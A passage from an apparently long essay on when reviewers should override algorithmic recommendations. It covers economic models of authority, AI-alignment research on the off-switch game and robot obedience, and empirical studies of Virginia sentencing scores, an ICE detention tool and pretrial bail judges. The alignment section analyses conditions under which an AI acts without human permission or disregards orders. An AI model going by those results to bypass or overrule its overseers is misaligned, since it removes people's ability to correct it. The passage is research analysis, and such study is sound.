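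McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, separate the same quantities for yes-or-no decisions, without assuming a particular form for the reviewer's errors. The expected outcome with a reviewer is the expected outcome if every recommendation were followed, plus the expected gain or loss from the reviewer's departures. This gain or loss is the difference between *F*(*π*) and *F*(*A*) in the notation of Tschiatschek and colleagues. It can be positive or negative because the reviewer may have private information and may not share the designer's objective.

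The reassuring result about well-meaning reviewers assumes that the agency's loss is a sum over separate cases. Equal support for men and women across offices North and South is not such a sum, which is why even well-meaning and well-informed advisers could widen the gap between men and women. The model also leaves out the value of the adviser's time. If the time spent on an interview is worth more to the agency than the 6 units of loss the interview removes, the agency would do better to skip it, however good the adviser is.

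### The right to decide and the effort to find out

The calculation also treats the quality of the adviser's information as fixed, although advisers who expect to be overruled have less reason to interview carefully. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models this problem by distinguishing formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what happens. The principal and the agent each put effort into finding out what the possible projects are worth. A well-informed principal with formal authority picks her own favourite. If she is poorly informed and the agent's aims are similar enough to hers, she approves the agent's proposal, because she might pick something worse herself.

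Suppose an agency gains 100 from the best action in a case and an average of 70 from the action its adviser prefers. If nobody investigates successfully, the agency takes no action and gains zero. Managers can reverse advisers' decisions, and they find the best action themselves in half of all cases. Advisers, who expect to be reversed, investigate successfully in only 40 percent of cases. The agency's expected gain per case is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 70 = 64.

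If the agency makes advisers' decisions final and they respond by investigating successfully in 80 percent of cases, its expected result is 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 100 = 66. If their success rate stayed at 40 percent, the expected result would be only 58. Giving up control improves the expected result here only because it makes the advisers work harder.

The distinction between formal authority and real control also applies to a reviewer and an algorithm. Aghion and Tirole describe superiors who supervise so many matters that they approve proposals they would have rejected if they had looked into them. An adviser with a full waiting room is in the same position. She has the formal authority, but if she has no time to learn anything about the case, the best she can do is accept the algorithm's recommendation, so the algorithm has the real control.

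*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) applies similar reasoning to AI. In its model, the AI's choices are closer than the human's to what the principal wants, but the human has to be motivated to learn about the options. A principal who wants that effort is more likely to let the human decide and to invest less in making the AI reliable. The most accurate algorithm can therefore be the wrong choice, even without considering which errors a reviewer could fix.

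The jobseeker is another source of information and also has interests. *Adversarial Elicitation* (2026) considers a decision maker who fears that the informed party will work against her. It interprets commitment to a fixed rule as an algorithm and retained discretion as human oversight, and finds that each makes the other more effective at drawing out information. Comparing how accurate people and algorithms are on their own would not reveal this benefit.

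### When a machine should wait for permission

Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, have reached closely related results by asking when a machine should let a person overrule it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that aims to serve a human but is uncertain what the human wants. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. Switching off is worth zero.

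Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting immediately is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average. If the robot waits for a human who never makes a mistake, the action goes ahead only when it is good, which is worth 6 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. They compare this to the theorem that free information never has negative expected value. The same reasoning explains why the adviser with no value gap and correct weighting can't do harm.

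If the human instead makes the wrong choice with probability *q*, waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *q*) − 0.4 × 10 × *q* = 6 − 10*q*.

This is more than 2 only if *q* is below 0.4. The threshold equals the robot's chance of being wrong if it acts, so the human has to err less often than the robot would. For an action that is 95 percent likely to be good, the human would have to err less than 5 percent of the time. Hadfield-Menell's team give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler's judgement is poor, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

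People also tend to make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with a "noisily rational" human, who allows an action of value *U* with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*U*/*β*)), where a larger *β* means more mistakes. With *β* = 5 and stakes of ±10, the human errs about 12 percent of the time, and waiting is worth 4.8. If only the stakes change, to ±1, the error rate rises to 45 percent, and the robot should act without asking.

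A robot that is certain about the action's value has no reason to wait for anyone who might get it wrong. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a version of the problem where the human first communicates a preference. In that version, if the human is boundedly rational, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. But designers can't solve the problem by making robots as uncertain as possible, because in simulations by Hadfield-Menell's team, a robot with more uncertainty than its evidence justified waited more readily but was less useful.

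These results assume that the human knows what the action is worth and tends to choose accordingly, and that asking has no downside. The human's preferences also define the goal, so there is no value gap. An employment adviser, by contrast, works toward a goal that belongs to the agency. For the formula to apply to an adviser, *q* would have to count every decision that goes against the agency's objective, whether the adviser misread the case or disagreed about what mattered.

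The human in the off-switch game also knows everything that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its main example, an assistant is about to run code that deletes files. Only the user knows whether the computer has the old or the new operating system, and only the assistant knows which of the two the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely. Running matching code has a payoff of 3 on the old system and 5 on the new one. Code for the new system crashes the old one, for a payoff of -5, and code for the old system fails on the new one, for a payoff of -1.

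If the assistant always asks, the user does best to refuse on the old system and agree on the new one, for an average of 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average is 1.75. An assistant that never asked could get no more than 0.5, so review helps, but reviewing every case is not the best policy. Always asking does worse than asking selectively because the assistant makes the same request whichever code it has. If it could tell the user which code it had, the user could make every decision and average 2. Garber and colleagues prove that whenever one side can communicate everything it has observed, the other can safely have sole authority. They also show that partial remedies can backfire, since giving the human more information sometimes means the AI should defer less.

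### When a machine should disobey

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a robot that can disregard a human's orders and starts out not knowing the human's preferences, but learns about them from the orders. They prove that blind obedience is the best policy only if the human is perfectly rational. Otherwise, a robot that acts on its best estimate of the human's preferences does better on average, because it can recognise some orders as mistakes. The more mistakes the human makes, the more the robot can eventually gain by disregarding orders, but the more slowly it learns.

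The proof assumes that the human's preferences stay fixed and that the robot has a correct model of how the human makes mistakes and which features of the world the human cares about. In simulations with ten relevant features, removing some of them from the robot's model could make the robot do worse than a blindly obedient one. Adding irrelevant features did much less damage. The robot became more obedient but still did better than a blindly obedient one.

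When a person has private information, the algorithm is missing a feature. Any system that tried to learn from the file which overrides to discount would, for example, treat the Austrian adviser's override for the half-finished payroll course as a mistake. Milli and colleagues suggest a safeguard. The robot obeys for an initial period and checks how often it would have refused a first order based on its own model. If the answer is often, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. An agency could examine its override records in a similar way, but its task would be harder because its advisers may have a value gap, while Milli and colleagues assume that the human never has the wrong goal.

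### Learning which cases to review

In *The Oversight Game* (2025), Overman and Bayati extend the off-switch problem to a series of decisions. At each step, an AI either acts ("play") or defers ("ask"), and a human simultaneously chooses to "trust" or "oversee". The human can correct the AI only if it asks and the human oversees. The human is like an adviser who can change only the cases that the software refers.

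The paper's main theorem is that, under two assumptions, if the AI benefits from switching from asking to playing, the switch can't make the human worse off. First, whenever either player changes policy, the change in that player's expected reward must equal the change in a single function that both players share. Second, apart from this shared function, the human must gain nothing from being asked more often.

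The theorem follows almost directly from these assumptions, so its practical value depends on whether a designer can meet them. The simplest way is to give both players the same reward, as Overman and Bayati do in their main experiments, but then whatever is good for the AI is good for the human by definition. They also prove a version for imperfectly shared goals. If each player's reward differs from a common reward by at most *κ* per step, the human loses at most 4*κ*/(1 − *γ*), where *γ* is the weight on the next step relative to the current one. When *γ* is 0.99, this bound is 400*κ*, so it allows a large loss even if the differences per step are small.

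One experiment used a grid in which lava blocked the route the AI had learned. The penalty was 50 points for entering lava and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. The simulated human could recognise danger but didn't know the way to the goal, and corrected the AI by picking a safe move at random. After training, the pair avoided the lava entirely and still reached the goal, and each player intervened in about 28 percent of steps.

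The other experiment involved tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock, with two language models playing the AI and the human. On 30 test tasks, the AI asked at 99.4 percent of risky steps and 3.9 percent of safe ones, and the simulated human oversaw 99.8 and 2.7 percent, respectively. This is good evidence that two learners with a common reward can agree on which steps a reviewer should check. The experiment did not test the reviewer's judgement, because its rules made every risky step safe once the AI asked and the simulated human oversaw. In the terms of the off-switch example, *q* was zero whenever a review took place.

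## Overrides that follow the reviewer's own values

The training example showed how large a value gap an agency can tolerate. Measuring the gaps in practice requires records of what reviewers did with real recommendations, which Virginia's felony courts have kept for decades. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges there adjusted their sentences in response to a risk score, but departed from its recommendations in systematic ways that suggest they had other aims. The score led to no detectable reduction in incarceration or gain in public safety.

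### What Virginia wanted from its risk score

In 1994 Virginia's legislature abolished parole, required offenders to serve at least 85 percent of their sentences and lengthened the sentences for violent crimes. To free up prison beds, it also set a goal of diverting 25 percent of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison. The new Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission had to use a risk score to identify which offenders to divert.

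Stevenson and Doleac (2019), the working paper that preceded the published article, describes how the score worked. The Commission studied 1,500 nonviolent offenders to find what predicted a new felony conviction within three years of returning to the community. A probation officer or prosecutor added up points for the offence, criminal record, age, gender, employment and marital status. Being under 30 added 13 points, more than the 9 added for five or more earlier spells in jail or prison. The Commission set a cutoff to pick out the lowest-risk quarter and recommended diversion for anyone below it. Diversion meant probation or another sentence without custody, though for someone facing more than a year in prison it could also mean a shorter jail term.

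Courts across the state began using the score in July 2002. It applied to drug, larceny and fraud cases where the defendant had no violent conviction and the state's sentencing guidelines called for jail or prison. If the score was low enough, the judge saw a ticked box labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" just below the guidelines' sentence range.

Judges had to give written reasons for any sentence outside the guidelines. But the ticked box only added diversion to the sentences the guidelines allowed, so a judge could ignore it and impose the usual jail term without explaining why.

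### How judges used it

To find out whether the recommendation affected sentences, Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants just above the cutoff with those just below it. The two groups are nearly alike except for the ticked box, so a jump in sentences at the cutoff is probably due to the recommendation. In the first two years, sentences were 1.75 months longer just above the cutoff, compared with a sample average of 10.7 months (Stevenson and Doleac 2023, *Online Appendix* to the published article). In the working paper, they also found that defendants just above the cutoff were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison.

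The recommendation influenced judges, but they followed it in only 44 percent of the cases where it called for diversion. They diverted 16 percent of the defendants who had no such recommendation. An earlier policy brief, Stevenson and Doleac (2018), found that the strictest judges diverted about 20 percent of low-risk offenders and the most lenient almost 70 percent.

Stevenson and Doleac found that judges consistently sentenced some groups of defendants more leniently or more harshly than their risk scores implied. Among defendants with the same risk score and the same recommended sentence under the guidelines, those under 23 received sentences about 23 percent shorter than older defendants did. Women's sentences were about 12 percent shorter than men's, and unemployed defendants' sentences were 7 to 9 percent shorter than those of defendants with jobs. Black defendants' sentences were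 12 to 15 percent longer than other defendants'.

The leniency towards young people is the clearest sign of a difference in values. Youth weighs heavily against a defendant in the score because young people reoffend more, but judges have traditionally counted it in the defendant's favour because they see young people as less to blame for what they do.

Some of these overrides may reflect prosecutors' values rather than judges', because most felony convictions in Virginia come from guilty pleas, often with a sentence that the prosecutor has negotiated and the judge only approves.

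The score's influence also faded. In the working paper, the jump in sentences at the cutoff was largest in the first two years and statistically indistinguishable from zero in most later periods. Judges diverted 45 to 50 percent of low-risk defendants in the early years and 35 to 40 percent in the later years, up to 2017. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that the effects of novelty and training may have worn off, or that judges tried the score and did not find it useful.

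### Why incarceration and reoffending did not fall

Stevenson and Doleac measured the overall effect by comparing defendants who were eligible for the score with defendants who were not, before and after its introduction. This removes any trend that affected both groups equally. Across about 64,700 cases, eligible defendants' chance of jail or prison rose by 1.0 percentage point relative to ineligible defendants (standard error 0.8), and their chance of a new felony conviction within three years rose by 0.8 points (standard error 0.5). Neither change is distinguishable from zero, but the first estimate is precise enough to rule out a large fall in incarceration.

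Stevenson and Doleac write in the working paper that judges responded as much to the absence of a recommendation as to the recommendation itself, which is why the total could stay the same while individual sentences changed. Judges became more lenient with low scorers and harsher with high scorers, although the form recommended nothing new for high scorers. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes a separate study of over 50,000 Virginia convictions, which found that the recommendations made low-risk offenders 16 percent more likely to avoid incarceration for drug crimes, 11 percent for fraud and 6 percent for larceny. These figures leave out the high scorers, so they are compatible with no overall change.

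Virginia's separate score for sex offenders had nearly the opposite of its intended effect. It could only raise the upper limit of the recommended sentence, by 50, 100 or 300 percent depending on the score. Yet after courts adopted it, people convicted of rape became 5 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences became about 24 percent shorter. The working paper's preferred explanation is that a low score gives judges political cover, because they can point to it if someone they treated leniently reoffends. Several judges offered this theory in interviews.

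The score for nonviolent offenders might still have reduced crime by moving jail places from low-risk to high-risk people, but it did not. The working paper found no sign that jail makes high-risk people more likely to offend later, which could have explained this result. Defendants just above the cutoff, who got longer sentences, were 8 percentage points less likely to face a new felony charge within three years and 6 points less likely within seven.

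Leniency towards the young limited the gain, since age is one of the best predictors of reoffending. But the score was also a weak predictor. If you picked one person who went on to reoffend and one who did not, the first would have the higher score only 57.9 percent of the time. A machine learning model that Stevenson and Doleac built with more data reached 59.1 percent. Even judges who followed every recommendation could not have prevented much crime using such a score, so overrides better explain why incarceration did not fall than why reoffending did not.

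### If judges had followed every recommendation

Stevenson and Doleac also simulated strict adherence by replacing the actual sentences with the recommended ones. Because "diversion" could mean several things, they tried four versions in the appendix. In all four, low scorers who faced jail get no custody, but what happens to everyone else differs.

| Low scorers facing prison | High scorers | Chance of incarceration | Sentence length | Under-23s' chance of incarceration, relative to older defendants |
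|---|---|---|---|---|
| No custody | Actual sentence | −19 points | −40% | +12 points |
| 12 months in jail | Actual sentence | −7 points | −12% | +8 points |
| 12 months in jail | Average for similar cases | +5 points | −20% | +11 points |
| No custody | Average for similar cases | −7 points | −51% | +16 points |

Sentences get shorter in every version, and incarceration falls in three of the four. The exception is probably due to the use of averages. The average sentence for people with a given score is almost never zero, so high scorers whom judges did not jail all get some jail time in the simulation.

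The published article describes the trade as less incarceration in exchange for longer sentences for young people. The last column of the table shows the effect on young defendants relative to older ones, but the absolute effect on the young depends on the version. About 27 percent of eligible defendants were under 23. That share implies that in the first version, the chance of incarceration would fall by about 22 percentage points for older defendants and about 10 for the young. In the third version, it would rise by about 13 points for the young. In practice, introducing the score widened the gap between young and old by only about 4 points, so judges shielded the young from much of the effect.

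The simulated effect on racial disparities is less clear. In the first version, Black defendants' sentences lengthen by about 18 percent relative to white defendants', but the difference is not distinguishable from zero in the other three.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi estimate that strict adherence would also have led to slightly more reoffending, and they consider the simulated result as a whole to be in line with the legislature's main objective. The reoffending estimate is tentative because it assumes that the people judges jailed would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. Nobody can check this directly because of the selective labels problem, where outcomes are visible only for some decisions, in this case release. If the people judges jailed were more dangerous than released people with the same scores, releasing them would have led to more reoffending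 than estimated.

The overrides substantially set back the legislature's goal. Whether judges were right to protect young defendants anyway is a moral question that can't be answered from the simulation.

### An immigration tool that changed after its users did

Virginia's legislature and its judges are separate branches of government. In US immigration detention, by contrast, a single agency employs the reviewers and controls the algorithm, so it can respond to overrides by changing what the algorithm recommends.

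Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used a program called the Risk Classification Assessment since 2012 to recommend whom to detain and whom to release. An officer answers questions about the migrant, the program makes a recommendation based on flight risk and danger to the public, and the officer accepts or overrides it. At first the agency kept the program's workings secret. Evans and Koulish (2020) were the first to obtain the algorithm and publish its method, in *Manipulating Risk*.

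A 2015 review by the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, found that officers overrode nearly 22 percent of the program's decisions in its first year, according to Vice. ICE changed the algorithm in 2014, and the override rate fell to 7.6 percent. Because the software had changed, the drop does not necessarily mean that officers had come to trust it more. ICE could have lowered the rate by bringing the recommendations closer to what officers were already doing, or by having the program refer more of the difficult cases to supervisors.

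Then, in 2015, ICE removed the program's option to recommend release on bond, according to records that the New York Civil Liberties Union obtained and The Intercept (2020) reported. In February 2017, soon after Donald Trump took office, officers began to disagree with the program's recommendations, and the pattern of releases started to change. On 5 June 2017, ICE removed the recommendation to release. From then on, the program could only recommend detention or refer the case to a supervisor (Hausman, 2025, *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*).

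An ICE spokesman acknowledged the change and added that staff could still override the program, according to a news report quoted in the complaint in *New York Civil Liberties Union v. United States Immigration and Customs Enforcement*. The department said the change would "better align" the agency's processes with an executive order on border security, according to ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'*. The order, which Trump had signed early in his presidency, called for an end to "catch and release".

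The timing fits the idea that officers' overrides reshaped the program. But it also fits a simpler explanation, that the officers and the program both changed in response to the new president's policy, and the officers changed first because people can change their habits faster than an agency can rewrite software. In explaining the change to the program, the department mentioned the order but not the overrides. If the simpler explanation is right, the officers who dissented in February were not putting their own values ahead of the designer's, because the designer's objective had changed and the program was still recommending what the previous administration had wanted.

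Either way, the new version affected decisions. Hausman uses the suddenness of the June change to estimate that the new version cut releases from around 10 percent of all decisions to around 5 percent. According to the news report in the complaint, the number of immigrants without a criminal history whom ICE booked into detention tripled, to more than 43,000 in 2017. But that figure compares whole years, so it also reflects every other change in enforcement.

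The June change also altered which decisions counted as overrides, even if officers' views stayed the same. When the old program recommended releasing someone, an officer had to override it to detain that person. After the change, an officer had to override the program to release the same person, unless it referred the case to a supervisor.

### Why an override does not reveal its motive

Suppose a risk score implies that a 20-year-old has a 30 percent chance of committing another felony, and the policy is to jail anyone above 25 percent. Three judges each give such a defendant probation.

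The first accepts the 30 percent figure but will tolerate a risk of up to 40 percent with someone so young. The second agrees with the policy but puts the risk at 15 percent after learning that the defendant has started an apprenticeship and moved away from the friends he used to steal with. The third also agrees with the policy and estimates 15 percent, but only because the defendant spoke well in court.

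The court's database would contain three identical overrides, even though the first came from a difference between the judge's values and the legislature's, the second from private information and the third from an error. A legislature that wanted its policy followed would have reason to restrict the first judge, leave the second alone and train the third.

Judges also weigh aims other than risk, so researchers can't safely infer a judge's forecast from the sentence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this the omitted payoff problem. Stevenson and Doleac argue that earlier studies may have overestimated how badly judges forecast, because a study that assumes judges care only about risk will count deliberate mercy as a mistake.

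Some overrides have a more practical cause. The 2018 policy brief notes that some Virginia judges might have liked to divert more people but felt that their area lacked alternatives to jail. However, diversion rates were also low in many of the state's most populous counties, so a lack of alternatives is unlikely to explain most of the overrides.

Virginia judges didn't have to give reasons for ignoring a diversion recommendation, so the written record is little help in learning their motives. The working paper cites a survey in which half of the state's judges said they always or almost always considered the score, and 38 percent said they relied mainly on judicial experience. One judge told researchers, "I also don't go to psychics." Answers like these describe a general attitude but don't explain why a judge chose a particular sentence.

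Stated reasons can also be wrong. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a bail experiment in which a rule using only two factors best described the decisions of about three quarters of the participants. Judges who set bail generally say they consider many more factors.

Patterns across many cases provide better evidence about a reviewer's values. Private information should favor some young defendants and count against others, but in Virginia, judges' departures for young defendants mostly went in the same direction. The working paper found that judges were 6 to 7 points more likely to divert people under 23 than older people with similar scores, whether or not the form recommended diversion.

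Judges might still have been correcting the score if it overstated young people's risk. Stevenson and Doleac tested this by adding their own machine learning estimate of risk to the comparison. The leniency towards the young should have shrunk if judges were responding to a risk that the new estimate captured better, but it stayed at about 23 percent. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because the new estimate was barely more accurate than the old score and did not include anything a judge might have noticed in the courtroom.

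Under the same test, Black defendants' sentences remained about 12 percent longer. Statistically, the two patterns look much alike. It is reasonable to read leniency toward young defendants as a principle about culpability and longer sentences for Black defendants as a sign of bias, but the data alone don't justify that distinction. It rests on the fact that courts have long accepted youth as grounds for mercy, while race is not a legitimate ground for a longer sentence.

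Outcomes are most useful for detecting private information. Suppose judges give probation to 100 young defendants whose scores imply a 30 percent risk of reoffending. If only 15 of them reoffend, the judges probably had information that the score left out. If 30 reoffend, the judges probably had no such information, but they may have either knowingly accepted the risk, like the first judge in the example, or misjudged it, like the third. There is also no outcome to check for people with low scores whom judges send to jail. Comparing judges who release equal shares of defendants avoids part of this problem.

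Showing reviewers the predicted probability could help distinguish overrides based on values from those based on mistaken forecasts. A judge who had underestimated the risk might change the decision, while one who had accepted the risk because the defendant was young would have no reason to. Virginia's form could not help in this way because it ranked defendants without giving their probability of reoffending.

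Changing the recommendation while the cases stay the same is another way to test how firmly reviewers hold their views. ICE unintentionally ran such a test in June 2017. An officer with a strong reason to release someone, whether a fact about the case or a conviction about detention, could still have done so without the program's recommendation. Releases fell by about half, which suggests that many of the earlier ones had depended on the recommendation.

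## Overrides that use information the algorithm lacks

Virginia's judges could pursue many aims in sentencing, so it is hard to tell from their records how well they assessed a case. Bail judges in one large mid-Atlantic city have a narrower job. By law, they must release most defendants before trial while minimising misconduct, meaning missed court dates and new arrests. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that about 90 percent of these judges made worse decisions than the algorithm when they overrode it, and about 10 percent made better ones.

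The city was one of the first in the country to adopt a pretrial risk score. The algorithm adds up points for facts such as age at first arrest, earlier convictions and pending charges. It gives each defendant a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of a new arrest, and another for the risk of missing court. The recommendation is to detain defendants who score a 6 for new arrests and to release everyone else, often with regular check-ins.

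Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. The algorithm recommended detention in about 16 percent of them. Judges overrode 54 percent of those recommendations and 12 percent of the recommendations to release.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

Researchers can't easily tell whether these overrides helped, because they never learn how detained defendants would have behaved if released. This selective labels problem also limited the Virginia simulation.

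Suppose a judge sees 100 defendants and releases 80. The algorithm would also release 80, and 70 people are on both lists. Of the 80 people the judge releases, 13 commit misconduct, including 9 of the 70 on both lists. The algorithm's list has those 70 plus 10 people whom the judge detained. Between 9 and 19 people on the algorithm's list would commit misconduct, depending on how those 10 would have behaved. The judge's 13 falls within that range, so no one can tell from the records who chose better.

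Dropping the 10 detained people from the comparison would be unfair to the judge, who may have had good reasons to detain them. Assuming the best or the worst about them isn't much use either. When Angelova and colleagues did this with real data, they found that anywhere from 0 to 98 percent of judges could have done worse than the algorithm.

### Filling the gap with other judges' decisions

Their solution relies on how the court schedules its judges. The court runs day and night, and about 60 judges take turns, so which judge a defendant gets depends on the time and place of arrest. Among defendants who arrive in comparable shifts, the assignment is close to random, so each judge sees roughly the same mix of people. For every defendant a strict judge detains, lenient judges have released similar ones.

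The researchers next estimated what the misconduct rate would be if judges released every defendant with a risk score at or below some cutoff, which is the group an algorithm with that cutoff would release. For each judge, they plotted the share of this group the judge released against the misconduct rate among those released. If one judge had released the entire group, the rate among that judge's defendants would be the estimate. Otherwise, the researchers drew a line through the judges' results and extended it to a release rate of 100 percent. For instance, if 12 percent of released defendants commit misconduct under judges who release 80 percent of the group, and 13 percent do under judges who release 90 percent, the line reaches 14 percent at full release.

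In the real data, the line gave a misconduct rate of 13.8 percent for the people the algorithm recommended releasing and 14.7 percent for all defendants. Angelova and colleagues repeated the exercise with cutoffs that would release anywhere from just under 70 percent of defendants to all of them.

They then compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. The judges' release rates ranged from just above 70 percent to over 95 percent, and a strict judge might see less misconduct simply because fewer defendants are released. Matching the release rates removes this effect, so any remaining difference in misconduct has to come from how the judge and the algorithm rank defendants. A judge who ranks defendants exactly as the algorithm does but uses a different cutoff for release will override many recommendations and still have the same misconduct rate as the algorithm at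 that judge's release rate.

Matching also makes it unnecessary to decide how bad it is to jail a harmless person compared with releasing a dangerous one. Suppose that in the example, the algorithm releases 80 people, 11 of whom commit misconduct, compared with 13 of the judge's 80. The algorithm then detains two more of the people who would commit misconduct. Since it and the judge both detain 20 people, it also detains two fewer harmless people, so it does better however we weigh the two kinds of error.

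However, comparing judges with the algorithm at equal release rates doesn't remove every difference in values. A judge who is merciful to the young, as Virginia's judges were, would release some risky young people in place of safer older ones, and in this comparison the mercy would look like bad forecasting. The law in this city forbids judges to pursue such aims, but they might do so anyway. Angelova and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison separately by race, age, education and severity of the charge. Favouring the young over the old can't affect a comparison among the young alone. In every subgroup, at least 74 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm.

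### Worse than a lottery

Misconduct was on average 2.4 percentage points higher (standard error 0.5) than it would have been if the judges had followed the algorithm at their own release rates. This difference is 15 percent of the average misconduct rate. Angelova and colleagues estimate that following the algorithm at those release rates would prevent about 300 offences a year.

They also estimate that 69 percent of judges did worse than a lottery that released the same number of people at random. The standard error is 14 percentage points, so the true share could be not much above 40 percent. The estimate that 90 percent did worse than the algorithm is more precise, with a standard error of 6 points. These numbers come from the 2023 working paper. The abstract of Angelova and colleagues' 2025 article in the *Review of Economic Studies* gives the same split of 90 and 10 percent, and again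 describes most judges' overrides as no better than random.

The algorithm was only slightly better than random release, which would give a misconduct rate of 14.7 percent regardless of how many defendants were released. Following the algorithm's recommendations, which would release about 84 percent of defendants, would give a rate of 13.8 percent. The actual rate among released defendants was 15.9 percent. So roughly half of the gap between the judges and the algorithm comes from the algorithm doing better than random release, and the other half from the judges doing worse than random release.

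A judge who followed the algorithm but sometimes decided on a whim would perform between the algorithm and the lottery, so carelessness alone doesn't explain doing worse than the lottery. To do worse, a judge has to release riskier people more readily than safer ones, perhaps by giving weight to the wrong facts. Alternatively, the extrapolation may have put the lottery's rate too low, since the estimate of 14.7 percent has a standard error of one percentage point. This uncertainty affects the comparison with the algorithm less. When Angelova and colleagues extended each line only as far as the most lenient judge, and assumed the best and the worst about everyone beyond that point, at least 87 percent of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

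Cash bail may be part of the explanation. A judge who sets it doesn't fully control who goes free, because release then depends on whether the defendant can pay, regardless of risk. The weaker judges set cash bail more often, and their results were particularly poor when they did.

If the city released every defendant, the misconduct rate among released defendants would fall from 15.9 to 14.7 percent, but the total amount of misconduct would rise. About 13 in every 100 defendants commit misconduct now, with 83 percent released, and nearly 15 would if all were released.

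### What the better judges did differently

The differences between judges tended to persist over time. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, and performance in the two halves had a correlation of 0.64 after they adjusted for statistical noise. A court could therefore, in principle, give more freedom to the judges who use it well.

Those judges would be hard to identify by their credentials. Years of experience, political affiliation and a law degree made no detectable difference, but former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely than other judges to be in the better group. Counting overrides would not help either, because good and bad judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, at similar risk scores and for defendants with similar records.

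The estimates for individual judges are too noisy to identify the best 10 percent, so the researchers labelled a judge "low-skill" if there was at least a 90 percent chance that the judge did worse than the algorithm, and "high-skill" otherwise. The high-skill group therefore probably includes some judges who were no better than the algorithm. On average, though, high-skill judges had misconduct rates 1.5 points below the algorithm's, and low-skill judges had rates 3.5 points above it.

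High-skill and low-skill judges used the recorded facts in much the same way but differed in how they used private information. The judges had a report on each defendant with details that didn't enter the score, such as the defendant's address, a fuller description of the charges and any warnings from a pretrial services officer. Low-skill judges were more reluctant than high-skill judges to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, though neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They were also more willing to release people whom the officer had flagged as a threat to a victim or the community, even though these warnings did predict misconduct.

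Low-skill judges also reacted more to things unrelated to the defendant. Judges sometimes hear the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime, such as a homicide, while on pretrial release. Usually a different judge had ordered the release, and the case reveals almost nothing about the next defendant. Over the four shifts after such a case, low-skill judges' release rates fell by an average of 5.6 points. A graph in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) shows the largest drop, about 12 points, two shifts after the case. High-skill judges' release rates did not change detectably. In Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's notation, low-skill judges' decisions included more *ε* along with *U*.

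In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, high-skill judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and the defendant's finances, while low-skill judges put more on demographic facts, particularly race.

These differences explain little of the gap. Angelova and colleagues built models to predict each group's decisions from the recorded facts and the details they had coded from the reports. The predictable part of the decisions accounts for about 1 of the low-skill judges' 3.5 points, and for almost none of the high-skill judges' advantage. This is puzzling because the judges had few other sources of information. They generally decided from the report before the hearing, which was by video and lasted less than five minutes. Perhaps the better judges noticed combinations of details, or points in the wording, that the researchers' coding missed.

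High-skill judges may instead have gotten better results without predicting misconduct any better. They were 9 percentage points more likely to order drug or alcohol treatment and 13 points more likely to order supervision. The method assumes that a defendant's potential for misconduct doesn't depend on which judge grants the release. If treatment and supervision prevent misconduct, judges who order them will get better results from the same defendants. The city would still benefit from such judges, but it could get the same benefit from an algorithm that recommended treatment.

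The study covers one city and 62 judges, all of whom saw the score, so it doesn't show how they would have done without one. The method also requires near-random assignment and a single agreed outcome, which rules out sentencing decisions like Virginia's. Replacing the city's simple points system with a machine learning model lowered misconduct by a further 0.4 points and raised the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm to 95 percent.

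Pressure on judges to follow the algorithm more often may not be enough to improve results. According to *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, bail judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before facing re-election and returned to normal shortly afterwards, but misconduct rates hardly changed.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

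A result from Dane County, Wisconsin, seems to favour the humans. The county used a different score, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which is used in many American courts. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the county's court commissioners saw the PSA's scores and recommendation in a random half of first hearings and decided without them in the other half. They chose between cash bail and a "signature bond", which releases the defendant without any payment.

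Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) report in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, the trial's final report, that the PSA changed commissioners' decisions but did not significantly change defendants' outcomes. Among people with the second-highest score for new crime, 45 percent got a signature bond when the commissioner saw the PSA and 58 percent when the commissioner did not. The share of all defendants with new criminal activity was 28 percent with the PSA and 27 percent without it. Missed court dates and days in jail did not change significantly either.

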